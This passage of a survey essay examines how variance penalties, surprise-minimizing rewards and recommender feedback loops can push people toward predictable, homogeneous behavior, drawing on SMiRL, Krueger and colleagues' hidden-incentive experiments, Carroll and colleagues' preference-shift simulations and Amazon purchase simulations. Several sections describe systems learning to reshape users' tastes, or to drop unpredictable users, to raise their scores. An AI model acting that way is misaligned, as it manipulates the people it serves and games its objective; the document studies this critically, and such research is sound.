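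The operator can leave things as they are or choose one of three alternatives. It can get the minority to behave exactly like the majority, at an average cost of 1.2 per user. It can serve the minority better without changing their behavior, which raises their mean outcome to 9 and leaves their variance at 4, at a cost of either 1.5 or 0.5. Or it can drop the minority and count only the remaining users. Costs are spread evenly over all users, so they lower the mean without adding variance.

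| What the system does | Mean after costs | Total variance | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.5 if only within-person variance counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.2 | 4.16 | 7.12 | 8.4 |
| Converts the minority (cost 1.2) | 8.8 | 1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Serves the minority better (cost 1.5) | 8.3 | 1.76 | 7.42 | 7.5 |
| Serves the minority better (cost 0.5) | 9.3 | 1.76 | 8.42 | 8.5 |
| Drops the minority | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

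Without a penalty, the score is just the mean after costs. Converting the minority then scores 8.8, compared with 9.2 for doing nothing, because it raises the average outcome by 0.8 but costs 1.2. The two options score the same when 9.2 − 4.16λ = 8.8 − λ, which gives a λ of about 0.13. Above that, the penalty makes conversion score higher than doing nothing, even though conversion lowers the mean after costs.

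Mean-variance policy iteration would find this change immediately if its only choices were to convert the minority or do nothing. It would first set y to 9.2. With that target and λ = 0.5, conversion scores 8.8 − 0.5 × (1 + 0.4²), or 8.22, and doing nothing scores 7.12. After it switches to conversion, y becomes 8.8 and the score rises to 8.3.

Whether conversion is the best choice depends on what the alternatives cost and on λ, the weight of the variance penalty. Conversion scores higher than better service if better service costs 1.5, but slightly lower if it costs 0.5. Even at 0.5, conversion scores higher again once λ exceeds about 0.66, because better service leaves the minority's outcomes varying as much as before and the penalty on that variance grows with λ.

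The table's last column shows scores under a penalty like Jain and colleagues', for a system that can identify each user at the start. At λ = 0.5, conversion now scores slightly less than doing nothing, and the two don't become equal until λ reaches about 0.67. Leaving the between-person term out of the penalty therefore raises the threshold for conversion about fivefold, even though the users and costs are the same.

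Dropping the minority has the highest score in every column. It would also score highest without a variance penalty, since removing the users with the worst outcomes raises the average from 9.2 to 10. The penalty increases the gain from 0.8 points to 2.38. But these scores count only the users who remain. If the dropped users stay in the calculation with an outcome of 0, the mean is 8, the variance is 16.8 and the score is −0.4, the lowest of all.

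A heavy enough penalty even rewards making some people worse off without helping anyone. If the majority's mean outcome fell from 10 to 8 and nothing else changed, the overall mean would drop to 7.6 and the variance to 2.24. At λ = 0.5, this change scores lower than doing nothing, but at λ = 1 it scores 5.36, against 5.04 for doing nothing.

### Costs, influence and what counts as an outcome

The algebra proves that a penalty on total variance rewards any reduction in the differences between users' average outcomes. Conversion raises the objective if the loss from carrying it out is less than the gain in the mean plus λ times the fall in variance. In the example, that limit is 0.8 without a penalty and 0.8 + 0.5 × 3.16, or 2.38, at λ = 0.5. The algebra doesn't show that the loss is below the limit in any real service, or that it is smaller than the loss from serving people better.

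The result also depends on assuming that conversion lowers everyone's outcome by the same amount, 1.2. If the whole reduction fell on the converted users instead, each would lose 6. Their mean outcome would be 4 instead of 10, and the total variance would rise to 6.76. Conversion would then score 5.42, well below doing nothing. A system gains from pushing people toward the majority only if the push doesn't leave them with much worse outcomes by the system's own measure.

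Conversion also requires that a system be able to change how its users behave, an ability Hardt and colleagues call performative power. Without it, the system can reduce the differences in users' outcomes only by serving them differently or by choosing whom to serve. In Jain and colleagues' building, the software could not make the random patch of floor steady, so it went around the patch. A service could similarly avoid the users whose results vary most. An insurer or a lender may find that easier than changing its customers.

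The variance in these formulas is the variance of a reward, which may have little to do with how people behave. Xia notes that in a service with queues, the variance of customers' waiting times can measure fairness. If everyone waits five minutes, that variance is zero, however different the customers are. A music service could play jazz for one listener and opera for another and get the same satisfaction score from both. A penalty puts more direct pressure on behavior when the reward measures behavior, such as energy use. Neither kind of reward measures people's lasting tastes.

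The effect of a given λ depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by a constant c multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c², as Luo and colleagues note. If the outcomes and costs in the two-group example were ten times larger, conversion would start to score higher than doing nothing at a λ of about 0.013 instead of 0.13. Luo and colleagues propose replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent draws and grows only in proportion to c. But if the two draws can come from different users, this measure still includes differences between users.

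Low variance also doesn't guarantee safety. *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) gives the example of a gambler who wins or loses $1 on each fair bet and has to stop when the money runs out. With two bets to go, a gambler with $1 has a 50% chance of going broke, and the variance of the final amount is 1.5. A gambler with $3 can't go broke in two bets, but the variance is 2. The gambler with $1 has the lower variance because the game may end after one bet. A user who has almost given up on a service can be highly predictable for the same reason, and a variance penalty would not flag that as a problem.

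### When the penalty adds variety

A penalty on variance can also lead a system to offer more variety. In finance, investors reduce the variance of their returns by buying assets that don't all rise and fall together. Wang and Zhu (2009), in *Portfolio Theory of Information Retrieval*, apply this idea to search results. They score a whole list of results by its expected relevance minus λ times the variance of that relevance. For two results with equal weight, the variance is

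(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their relevance and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is lowest when one result tends to be relevant exactly when the other is not.

For instance, 60% of people who search for "jaguar" might want the car and 40% the animal. A list of two pages about the car is fully relevant to the first group and useless to the second, so its relevance has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24. A list with one page about each is half relevant to everyone, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0. The mixed list scores higher when λ is above about 0.42.

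The penalty helps the minority here because a search engine doesn't change which jaguar people meant when they typed the word. It can serve them more evenly only by including results for both groups.

Wang and Zhu tested the method on six standard collections of documents. A positive λ tended to bring the first relevant result nearer the top. A negative λ, which rewards variance and favors documents similar to those already ranked high, improved a broader measure of the whole list's quality. They also tested the method on 20 topics with several subtopics each. With one of their scoring models, the first five results covered 32.4% of the subtopics, compared with 29.8% when the engine ranked documents by expected relevance alone.

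Wang and Zhu acknowledge that variance doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. Their method also needs good estimates of how the relevance of different items varies together. *Robust portfolio optimization for recommender systems considering uncertainty of estimated statistics* (2024) warns that errors in such estimates often make mean-variance choices perform badly. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (2025) instead models the uncertainty about what the user means and guards against the worst outcomes, so that people with an unusual meaning in mind still find something relevant.

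Making each list more varied does not make people less alike if everyone receives the same list, as with the four users who all ended up playing items A and B.

### When the variance isn't between people

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, penalize variance while training language models, but the variance is between the marks that a single answer receives. A judge model marks each answer on several criteria, such as whether a medical answer is accurate and whether it is complete. If training uses only the average mark, a high mark on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. Montero and colleagues first put the marks on a common scale and then combine them as

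−(1/k) ln(average of e^(−kZ))

where Z is the mark on one criterion. For small differences, this is close to the average mark minus k/2 times the variance between the marks. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) uses the same exponential form for returns, with episodes in place of criteria. Depending on the sign of its coefficient, that form either penalizes variance or rewards it.

An answer with marks of 1 and 1 has the same average as one with marks of 3 and −1, but with k = 0.5 the formula gives the first a score of 1 and the second about 0.13. The penalty depends on how much the marks within a single answer differ, not on how answers or users differ from one another. Two completely different answers both avoid it if each gets the same mark on all of its own criteria.

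Montero and colleagues trained models of three sizes with this method and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions. The largest model's best score averaged 0.254 over five training runs, compared with 0.207 under a similar method that averages the marks. The gap was wider by the end of training, when the scores were 0.217 and 0.042. The method gives the most weight to the criterion with the lowest mark, so if the judge is unreliable on one criterion, training may concentrate on the judge's mistakes.

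## Tests of systems rewarded for stable or predictable surroundings

Algebra can show which behavior an objective rewards, but not whether software will learn that behavior in training. Researchers have tested this with software that is rewarded for familiar surroundings, and with recommenders that do better when their users are easier to predict. Most of these tests used simulated people or none.

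### Learning to avoid surprise

Software that has to learn without a set task often gets points for novelty, so that it explores. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, did the opposite. Their method, surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning, gives an agent (the software that chooses the actions) more points the more its situation resembles those it has already met in the same episode. The agent keeps a statistical model of those situations and repeats three steps:

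1. It observes the current state s, such as the arrangement of blocks in a game, and earns log p(s), where p(s) is the probability of that state under the model.
2. It adds s to the model, which makes similar states more probable from then on.
3. It chooses its next action.

Surprise is −log p(s). With natural logarithms, the agent loses 0.69 points for a state with a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 points for one with a probability of 0.01. Every state changes the model, so the agent can also gain by acting now to make later states more familiar.

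For measurements such as speed or energy use, the model is usually a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Apart from a constant, the reward for a measurement s is then

−log σ − (s − μ)² / 2σ²

Dividing the squared distance by σ² means that a departure from the mean lowers the score more as the surroundings become steadier. Suppose the model's mean for the office worker Ana is 4 kilowatt-hours a day. If σ is 2, a day at 6 scores −0.69 − 0.5, or −1.19. If σ is 0.5, the same day scores 0.69 − 8, or −7.31. Under the basic variance penalty, with the same mean, the penalty for that day would be 4λ in both cases.

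Berseth and colleagues tried the method in games and robot simulations where things go wrong unless the agent acts. In Tetris, falling pieces pile up until the player loses, but completed rows disappear. The agent got no points for playing well, but a board that fills up keeps changing, while a nearly empty one looks much the same. By the end of training the agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied heaps of blocks, and their play got worse.

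In a shooting game, the surprise-minimizing agent learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated two-legged robots learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at them. A robot rewarded both for walking and for being in familiar states learned to walk faster than one rewarded only for walking, and it fell less often.

The agent's record determines what counts as familiar, and designers can fill that record in advance. When Berseth and colleagues put a picture of a checkerboard in the Tetris agent's record before it began playing, it arranged the falling pieces to resemble the checkerboard. A similar system acting on people would presumably try to reproduce the behavior in its early data, even if that behavior came from a small or unusual group.

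### The dark room

One objection to rewarding a system for avoiding surprise is that the surest way to avoid it is to sit in a dark, empty room. A system that acts on people and is rewarded this way would do best when those people do as little as possible.

Berseth and colleagues accept that in a static world their agent may settle for trivial behavior. They argue that in an unstable world, doing nothing leads to surprises, so keeping order takes skill. To test this, they estimated the entropy of the states each agent encountered, which is higher when the states are more varied. In Tetris, entropy was 11.9 lower for the surprise-minimizing agent than for a random agent, and 1.5 higher for a novelty-seeking agent. In the arcade game Berzerk, it was only 2.9 lower for the surprise-minimizing agent and 17.2 higher for the novelty-seeking one. Berzerk is therefore closer to the dark room, because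 random play is already almost as orderly as the agent could make it.

A second reply is that the agent tries to minimize total surprise over the whole episode, so it can be worth meeting more surprise early on if that means less later. In a simulated haunted house, the agent had to find doors that were in different places each time to reach a room where its pursuers couldn't follow. It learned to do this only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploring, and it then met more surprise at the start and much less later.

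Some related methods give the agent fixed expectations about what it should observe. An agent that expects food and daylight would find a dark room surprising. The basic version of SMiRL has no such expectations, because its record is empty at the start of each episode.

But the experiments partly support the objection. In the shooting game, the agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because a new one would start in a familiar situation. In Tetris, they could do the same by quickly stacking the pieces in a single tower. Berseth and colleagues prevented this by making the player invulnerable in the shooting game and letting Tetris episodes continue after a loss. A real service might have a similar shortcut if it can stop serving people who behave unpredictably, much as the hypothetical service with two groups of users gained by dropping the minority.

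### Steadier energy use in a simulated office

Arnold and colleagues applied the same reward to human behavior, in their simulation of software that sets hourly electricity prices for office workers. Each step of training is one day, and the reward for the day is

r = r_energy + α × r_SMiRL

r_energy is higher when the energy bill is lower. r_SMiRL is the bell-curve reward above, calculated for each hour and added up over the day. Unusually high use at 10 in the morning therefore lowers the reward even if the day's total is normal. The weight α corresponds to the penalty weight λ.

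Arnold and colleagues expected two benefits. Stable prices would let people adjust their habits instead of trying to make sense of a changing system. And since people are fairly predictable in aggregate, rewarding predictability might help the software learn faster.

A weight of 0.12 on the extra term worked best. With it, the software reached its best result after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without the term, and the final energy bills were equally low. Each step is a simulated day, so even the faster training would take about 137 years in a real office. A weight of 0.01 made little difference. At 0.25 and above, the final result was worse than without the term. Arnold and colleagues suggest that too much weight on familiar demand discourages the software from trying new prices.

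They also calculated the entropy of demand from its variance over the latest 100 days. Demand became steadier during training even without the extra term, but it was steadier with the term throughout.

By about step 80,000, the software with the extra term had eliminated energy use during the expensive hours, but use was concentrated just before them. Arnold and colleagues say this happened because the simulated workers are programmed to shift their use when prices are high, and the software learned to rely on that. They propose changing the reward so that use spreads more evenly.

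The bunching suggests that the workers came to use electricity at the same times, but Arnold and colleagues did not measure differences between workers. The reward doesn't require those differences to shrink. If it depends only on the office's total demand, for example, each worker's use can still vary. Suppose Ana uses 2 kilowatt-hours on days when Ben uses 12, and 6 on days when he uses 8. The total is 14 every day, although each worker's use changes by 4 kilowatt-hours. If the reward is based on each worker's use separately, steadier use by each worker raises it, but the workers can still settle at different levels.

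The workers were also simulated, so their responses reflect only the rule the programmers gave them. Real workers might ignore the prices or resent them. Arnold and colleagues intended the simulation as preparation for an experiment in a real office building, where workers would compete to save energy.

### How maximizing clicks could reward predictability

The office software's objective had an explicit term for predictability. Stuart Russell argues that a recommender can end up favoring predictable users without such a term, because it maximizes clicks.

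For example, a recommender might choose between videos about football and videos about cooking. A user with a mild interest in both clicks on half of whatever it shows, and a football enthusiast clicks on 90% of the football videos. If the recommender could turn the first user into the second, it would get 90 clicks per 100 football videos instead of 50. The user would also be more predictable, because a click with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which would fall from 0.25 to 0.09.

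However, more clicks don't always mean less variance. If a user clicks on 5% of the videos and the recommender raises that to 10%, the variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.09. Increasing clicks reliably reduces variance only when people already click more than half the time. Turning a user into a football enthusiast also serves the recommender's objective as well as turning them into a cooking enthusiast, so the recommender could push two similar users in opposite directions.

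In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told the US Senate that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommenders learn to change users' behavior over a long period so that their choices become more predictable. He expected this to increase polarization. He also said that the social media companies were too secretive for anyone outside them to test the idea on a large scale. He stated the claim more flatly that December in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), where he listed among the risks of existing systems that recommenders gradually modify people's preferences and personalities to turn them into "more predictable consumers of content".

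His argument assumes that training picks up benefits that arrive long after the recommendation that caused them.

### Incentives that ordinary training misses

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested that assumption by studying software that can become more accurate either by making better predictions or by changing what it has to predict.

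Their simplest test involves no users but gives a program the chance to reduce variance. In each round, the program guesses two random numbers, X and Y, which both average zero, and loses points for its squared errors. The best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for Y, then X will be exactly zero in the next round.

Suppose X and Y normally have a variance of 1 each. If the program guesses zero for both, its total squared error averages 2 per round. If it always guesses just over 0.5 for Y, the average falls to about 1.25, all of it from Y, because X no longer adds any error. The program does better in the long run by making a less accurate guess for Y that leaves it with less to predict.

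Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned this trick, because ordinary training adjusts each guess to reduce the error in the current round, but the benefit of a high guess for Y comes one round later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side and, at regular intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. A copy that happened to guess high for Y had an easier number to predict in the next round, so it was more likely to survive. With large populations and frequent replacement, the programs often learned to guess high, even though the objective was the same.

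In another test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns it half a point more now but reduces its reward in the next round by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only the immediate reward, so it should always defect. Agents trained with population-based training often cooperated anyway.

Even a standard learning method without population-based training led to mostly cooperative behavior in 10 of 30 runs from a particular starting point. The agent usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also collecting the reward for having cooperated in the previous round. Its records therefore made cooperation look better than it was in the short term. Designers can't be sure that a system will ignore long-term effects just because they set it to count only immediate ones.

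Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. They run many copies of the environment at once and move each learner to a different copy after every round. A learner that makes its surroundings easier to predict then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so it gains no advantage over its competitors. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was the setting with only 10 learners and replacement after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

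The remedy failed in a simulated news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. The software predicted which article a visitor would click and put that article at the top of the page. Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing an article increases users' interest in its topic, and that users visit more often when the top article interests them. Population-based training made the software accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and sped up the change in who visited. After a few hundred rounds, nearly all visits typically came from one type of user.

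The audience clearly became more alike, but mostly because other types of users stopped visiting. Krueger and colleagues measured how far each type's interests moved from where they began, which doesn't show whether different types came to like the same things.

Krueger and colleagues also stress that they built the influence on users into the simulation, so the test shows only that the training method can strengthen it. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only among programs that were more than 60% accurate. The results also depended on visiting habits changing faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues believe context swapping failed because the copies of the service developed different audiences, so what a learner found out in one copy could be wrong in the next.

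### Shifting tastes toward what is easy to satisfy

Russell helped write the simulation he cited in his Senate testimony. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximizes immediate engagement with one that plans ahead.

Carroll and colleagues represent each user's taste and each item as a direction on a circle. An item gives an engagement of 1 if it points the same way as the user's taste, 0 if it is at a right angle, and −1 if it points the opposite way. Users start with tastes around 130 degrees. They choose more consistently when their tastes are around 80 degrees, and much more consistently around 270. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so the researchers built the reward for predictability into the simulation. They also let users drift toward tastes that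 their feed seems likely to satisfy.

The recommender that planned ahead moved users far from their original tastes and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The short-sighted one had the same effect, but much weaker. Carroll and colleagues also ran a recommender that picked items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. With it, users' tastes stayed more spread out and drifted toward the other consistent region.

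If a recommender completely replaces a user's tastes, the user may enjoy everything it offers, so measuring engagement alone would not reveal a loss. Carroll and colleagues therefore define "safe shifts", meaning changes in taste that designers have some reason to trust, and penalize the recommender for departing from them. Their two standards are the tastes that users started with and the tastes that they would have developed under random recommendations. They score the items that users chose by both standards, and in the penalized versions the training objective gives equal weight to engagement and each of these two scores.

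| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead raised engagement by about 31%, but the items users chose had no value to them when judged by their original tastes. The penalty fixed most of this problem. Carroll and colleagues call the loss in engagement slight, but it was about 30% compared with the unpenalized recommender that planned ahead, which a company that depends on engagement would probably not consider slight.

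A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from 7,500 sequences of past recommendations and choices. They then trained a penalized recommender on users simulated by that model. Judged by the true tastes, it did almost as well, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The method requires designers to assume how tastes lead to choices. A moderately wrong assumption did little harm, but a worse one made the estimates less accurate.

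The users in this simulation ended up with similar tastes, but they also started with similar tastes, and all were easiest to satisfy in the same two regions. If different people were easiest to satisfy in different regions, the same training could make their tastes diverge. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that planning ahead favors predictable users than that it makes users alike.

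The penalty for moving users away from their starting tastes resembles Taguchi's loss with a separate target for each person. It protects the differences between users but also discourages each of them from changing. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody should want a system that actively keeps people's tastes fixed, so they added the second standard. But that standard uses random recommendations as a crude stand-in for how people would develop on their own, and the penalty may also block changes that users would welcome.

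Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a recommender would act on its incentive to change tastes, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Their results show that standard training can produce a recommender that exploits such an incentive if one exists. Data from deployed recommenders would be needed to show whether real tastes can be changed this way. Russell described the evidence fairly when he testified that simulations "suggest" they can, but his later statement goes beyond it.

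### One steady car among human drivers

Road experiments have tested how steadier surroundings affect real people. When Stern and colleagues used one controlled car to reduce stop-and-go waves on a circular track, fuel consumption fell by up to 40%, and up to 15% more cars passed a given point in the same time.

The track was 260 meters around, with no junctions, hills or obstacles. Traffic waves still formed, because each driver reacted to the car in front and small changes in speed grew as they passed from car to car. The controlled car stopped this growth by driving at about the average speed of the traffic. It let a gap open when the cars ahead sped up, and let the gap shrink instead of braking hard when they slowed, so the driver behind had a steady car to follow. Software controlled the car's speed in two of the three experiments and a trained human driver did so in the other, and the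 waves disappeared in all three.

The controllers followed fixed rules and did not learn from a score, but their purpose was to reduce variation. Hayat and colleagues, who later tested a similar idea on the highway near Nashville, describe the ideal as every car traveling at the same constant speed. Since nobody knows that speed in advance on a real highway, they suggest aiming for less variation over time. Even over 1.4 kilometers, the variance of speed was 50% lower behind their controlled car than in front of it.

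None of this shows that the drivers came to prefer steadier driving. Stern and colleagues had told them to drive as if in rush hour, follow the car ahead without falling behind, and catch up whenever a gap opened. These instructions, which stayed the same throughout, were meant to stop the drivers from smoothing out the waves themselves. The drivers also had no reason to change their style when the automatic control came on, since Stern and colleagues had asked them not to guess when that happened.

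Each run lasted only 7 to 10 minutes, which is very little time to form a habit. The waves also returned after the controlled car went back to ordinary driving, which is more direct evidence that the other drivers had not formed one. If they had learned to leave room and brake gently, the traffic should have stayed smoother even then.

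## Simulations of recommender systems and their users

Most recommender systems don't penalize variance. They show each user the items they predict that user will like most. They can still make users more alike, because predicting accurately from little data means treating unusual people as more ordinary than they are, and because each round of recommendations affects the data for the next.

### Why estimates lean toward the average

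A recommender often has very little data about a user. Netflix released more than 100 million film ratings from 480,189 customers, some of whom had rated fewer than 5 films and others more than 10,000. Mnih and Salakhutdinov (2007), in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, used these ratings to test a method that describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers. In its basic form, the method predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Training fits these numbers to the known ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. A user's numbers therefore move away from the average user's only as far as the ratings justify.

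The same principle applies to a single number. Suppose people rate science fiction on a scale from 1 to 10. Their long-run averages have a mean of 4.0 and a variance of 0.25, and any one rating differs from the person's own average by random noise with a variance of 1. The penalty is the noise variance divided by the variance of tastes, which is 4, and it works like four extra ratings of 4.0. After n ratings with an average of ȳ, the estimate is

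(nȳ + 4 × 4.0) / (n + 4)

For a user whose ratings average 5.0, the estimate is 4.33 (26 ÷ 6) after 2 ratings and 4.83 (116 ÷ 24) after 20.

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It adds some bias to the estimates to reduce their variance. The plain average of two ratings has no bias, but its variance is 0.5. The shrunken estimate moves only a third as far from 4.0 as the plain average, so its variance is one-ninth as large, or about 0.06. Its bias is two-thirds of the distance between the user's true average and 4.0. As in Taguchi's loss, the average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

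| User's true average | Squared error of the plain average of two ratings | Squared error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5.5 | 0.50 | 1.06 |

Shrinkage cuts the average error across all users from 0.5 to 0.17, which is why designers use it. But it makes the estimates worse for anyone whose true average is more than 1 point from the mean, which is about 5% of people if tastes follow a bell curve.

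Here the variance of the system's estimates falls, but users' behavior has not changed yet. If two users average 5.0 and 3.0 after two ratings each, the system's estimates for them are 4.33 and 3.67, which shrinks the gap from 2 points to 0.67. A recommender that relies on these estimates will show the two users more similar items than their ratings suggest.

In a small, difficult sample of the Netflix data, Mnih and Salakhutdinov found that for users with fewer than 5 ratings, their basic method did no better than predicting that every user would give each film its average rating. They improved it by pulling each user's estimate toward those of people who had rated the same films, instead of toward the whole population's. That helps someone with unusual tastes if the system has data on similar people.

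### How retraining creates a feedback loop

More ratings correct most of the bias, as the rise from 4.33 to 4.83 shows. But a recommender influences which ratings it receives. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of one user who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to recommend a drama to both first. Both rate it highly, so the system recommends more dramas, receives more high ratings and wrongly estimates that the two users have the same tastes.

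After each user has rated 20 dramas, the system's estimates for drama are accurate. Its estimates for horror and science fiction are still at the average, because neither user has rated any. Occasional random recommendations would reveal the difference between the two users, but most would be poor suggestions.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users, who each choose one item per round from a catalog that gains ten new items every round. Every item has a fixed value to each user, between 0 and 1, and users know about 98% of that value before choosing. They multiply the known value by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's position in their recommendations, and choose the item with the highest result. The multiplier is 0.57 for the second item and 0.16 for the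 tenth, so a user would choose an item worth 0.5 at the top of the list over one worth 0.8 in second place.

Chaney and colleagues tested four common kinds of recommender. These recommended the most popular items, items whose content matched the user's past choices, items the user's friends had chosen, or items picked by matrix factorization, the family of methods that includes Mnih and Salakhutdinov's. For comparison, they simulated random recommendations and an ideal recommender that knows every item's true value to every user. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same things even under ideal recommendations, so Chaney and colleagues measured how far the overlap between users' choices exceeded the overlap under the ideal recommender.

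If the recommenders trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. If they retrained after every round, the overlap rose above the ideal level for all four and kept rising, without a corresponding gain in the value users received. This happened both for pairs of users whom the system classified as similar and for random pairs. Among random pairs, recommending popular items raised the overlap most and matching content raised it least.

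Users who received less value relative to the ideal generally made choices that overlapped more with their nearest neighbor's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a recommender's compressed description of tastes fits some minorities badly, so these users end up with other people's favorites. Tastes were fixed in this simulation, so only choices became more alike.

### When one group supplies most of the data

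In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. Women were 28% of the users and supplied 25% of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, the recommender system trained on the current data and recommended films, and each simulated user picked one. The simulation then generated a rating for that film and added it to the user's record.

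Mansoury and colleagues also show how popularity bias can grow in such a loop. Suppose the data contain D ratings, the recommended films are on average θ points more popular than the films in the data, and users add K ratings of recommended films. The average popularity of films in the data then rises by

Kθ / (D + K)

If 100 new ratings are added to 1,000 existing ones, and the newly rated films are on average 10 points more popular, the average popularity rises by about 0.9 points, and the next round starts from that higher level. The derivation assumes that the system always recommends films more popular than those in its data. It shows that popularity bias accumulates if it exists, but doesn't explain where it comes from.

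In the simulation, the popularity of the recommended films rose with all three algorithms tested. The difference between men's and women's mixes of genres fell sharply. Women's records moved toward the original average of all users, which men's ratings dominated, while men's records moved slightly away from it. Women's records also ended up further from their starting point than men's did.

Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. The simulation could hardly have shown a change in tastes, because its users choose films by their position in the list, whether or not they like the genre. Their simulated ratings depend on how generously each user usually rates and on the film's average rating, but not on the user's favorite genres. A real woman who disliked the recommended films could ignore them or rate them badly, and the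 system could learn from that. The result also concerns the averages of two groups, so it doesn't show whether individual women became more like one another.

### Simulations based on real purchases

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used Amazon purchase histories volunteered by 2,191 customers, covering 1,561 product categories. After six months of real data, they simulated 24 months of purchases and retrained the recommender every month. Each simulated customer bought as many items per day as the real customer had. The researchers varied the adoption rate (the chance that a purchase comes from the recommender's list of 20 suggestions) from 0 to 100%.

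They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is the Gini deviation divided by the mean. It is 0 if purchases are spread evenly over categories and approaches 1 if nearly all are in one. As the adoption rate rose, each person's purchases became more even. At full adoption, the average individual coefficient was 11% to 35% lower than with no adoption, depending on the algorithm. But with most algorithms, the customers' combined purchases became more concentrated in a few categories.

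Customers became more alike with some algorithms and less alike with others. Barlacchi and colleagues measured likeness by the overlap between the categories two customers had bought from. Overlap rose most with LightGCN and MultiVAE, two algorithms based on neural networks. With LightGCN, it was up to 110% higher at full adoption than with no adoption. It rose moderately with two other algorithms. It fell slightly with Item-KNN, which recommends items that tend to be bought by the same customers as a person's past purchases, and by up to 33% with NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorization.

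LightGCN had such a large effect because it recommended only the 20 most popular categories, so everyone got practically the same list. NeuMF was the most accurate of the algorithms tested, so here better predictions went together with greater differences between customers.

A follow-up by the same group, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), tested eight algorithms on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm. On the Amazon data, the overlap between customers more than doubled with three of them, SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. In a test before the simulation, these three had recommended only 1.7%, 7.5% and 4.1% of the catalog, so they could hardly give people very different lists. The other five had recommended between 39% and 71%.

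The effect was much weaker on the Last.fm data, where overlap rose by at most about 15%. Each listener had far more artists to choose from than each Amazon customer had product categories. SpectralCF and BPR had also raised overlap only moderately in the 2025 simulation, although both studies used the same collection of Amazon histories. The second study kept a different set of customers and trained the algorithms with different settings, so a tendency to homogenize isn't a fixed property of an algorithm. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a similar split in an earlier simulation with film ratings, where recommendations based on content made sales less concentrated and those based on similar users' choices made them more concentrated.

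The follow-up also qualifies the finding that recommendations make each person's purchases more varied. That finding comes from comparing adoption rates at the end of the simulation. When Barlacchi and colleagues followed customers over time at a fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell with every algorithm and on both datasets. A higher adoption rate gave people a more even mix to begin with but didn't prevent the decline.

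They attribute the decline to the feedback loop, but they report it at every adoption rate, including zero, so at least part of it must come from how the simulated customers choose on their own. Longer purchase records may also contribute. Someone who has bought once from each of three categories has a Gini coefficient of 0, and the coefficient rises as repeat purchases build up, even if the person's habits stay the same. Comparisons between adoption rates avoid this problem because the number of purchases is the same at every rate.

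The Gini coefficient also measures how evenly people spread their purchases over the categories they already buy from, not how many categories they try. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, listeners' coefficients fell, but the number of listeners each artist had barely changed. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that people were dividing their listening differently among familiar artists instead of trying new ones.

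### A case where the loop reduced similarity

A simulation in which users become more alike doesn't prove that the feedback loop is responsible. Krauth and colleagues tested whether it was by using causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), which corrects the data for the system's own influence. The basic idea is to weight each rating by one divided by the chance that the system would recommend that item to that user. A rating counts twice if that chance was 50%, and 20 times if it was 5%. The weighted data resemble what the system would have collected by recommending at random.

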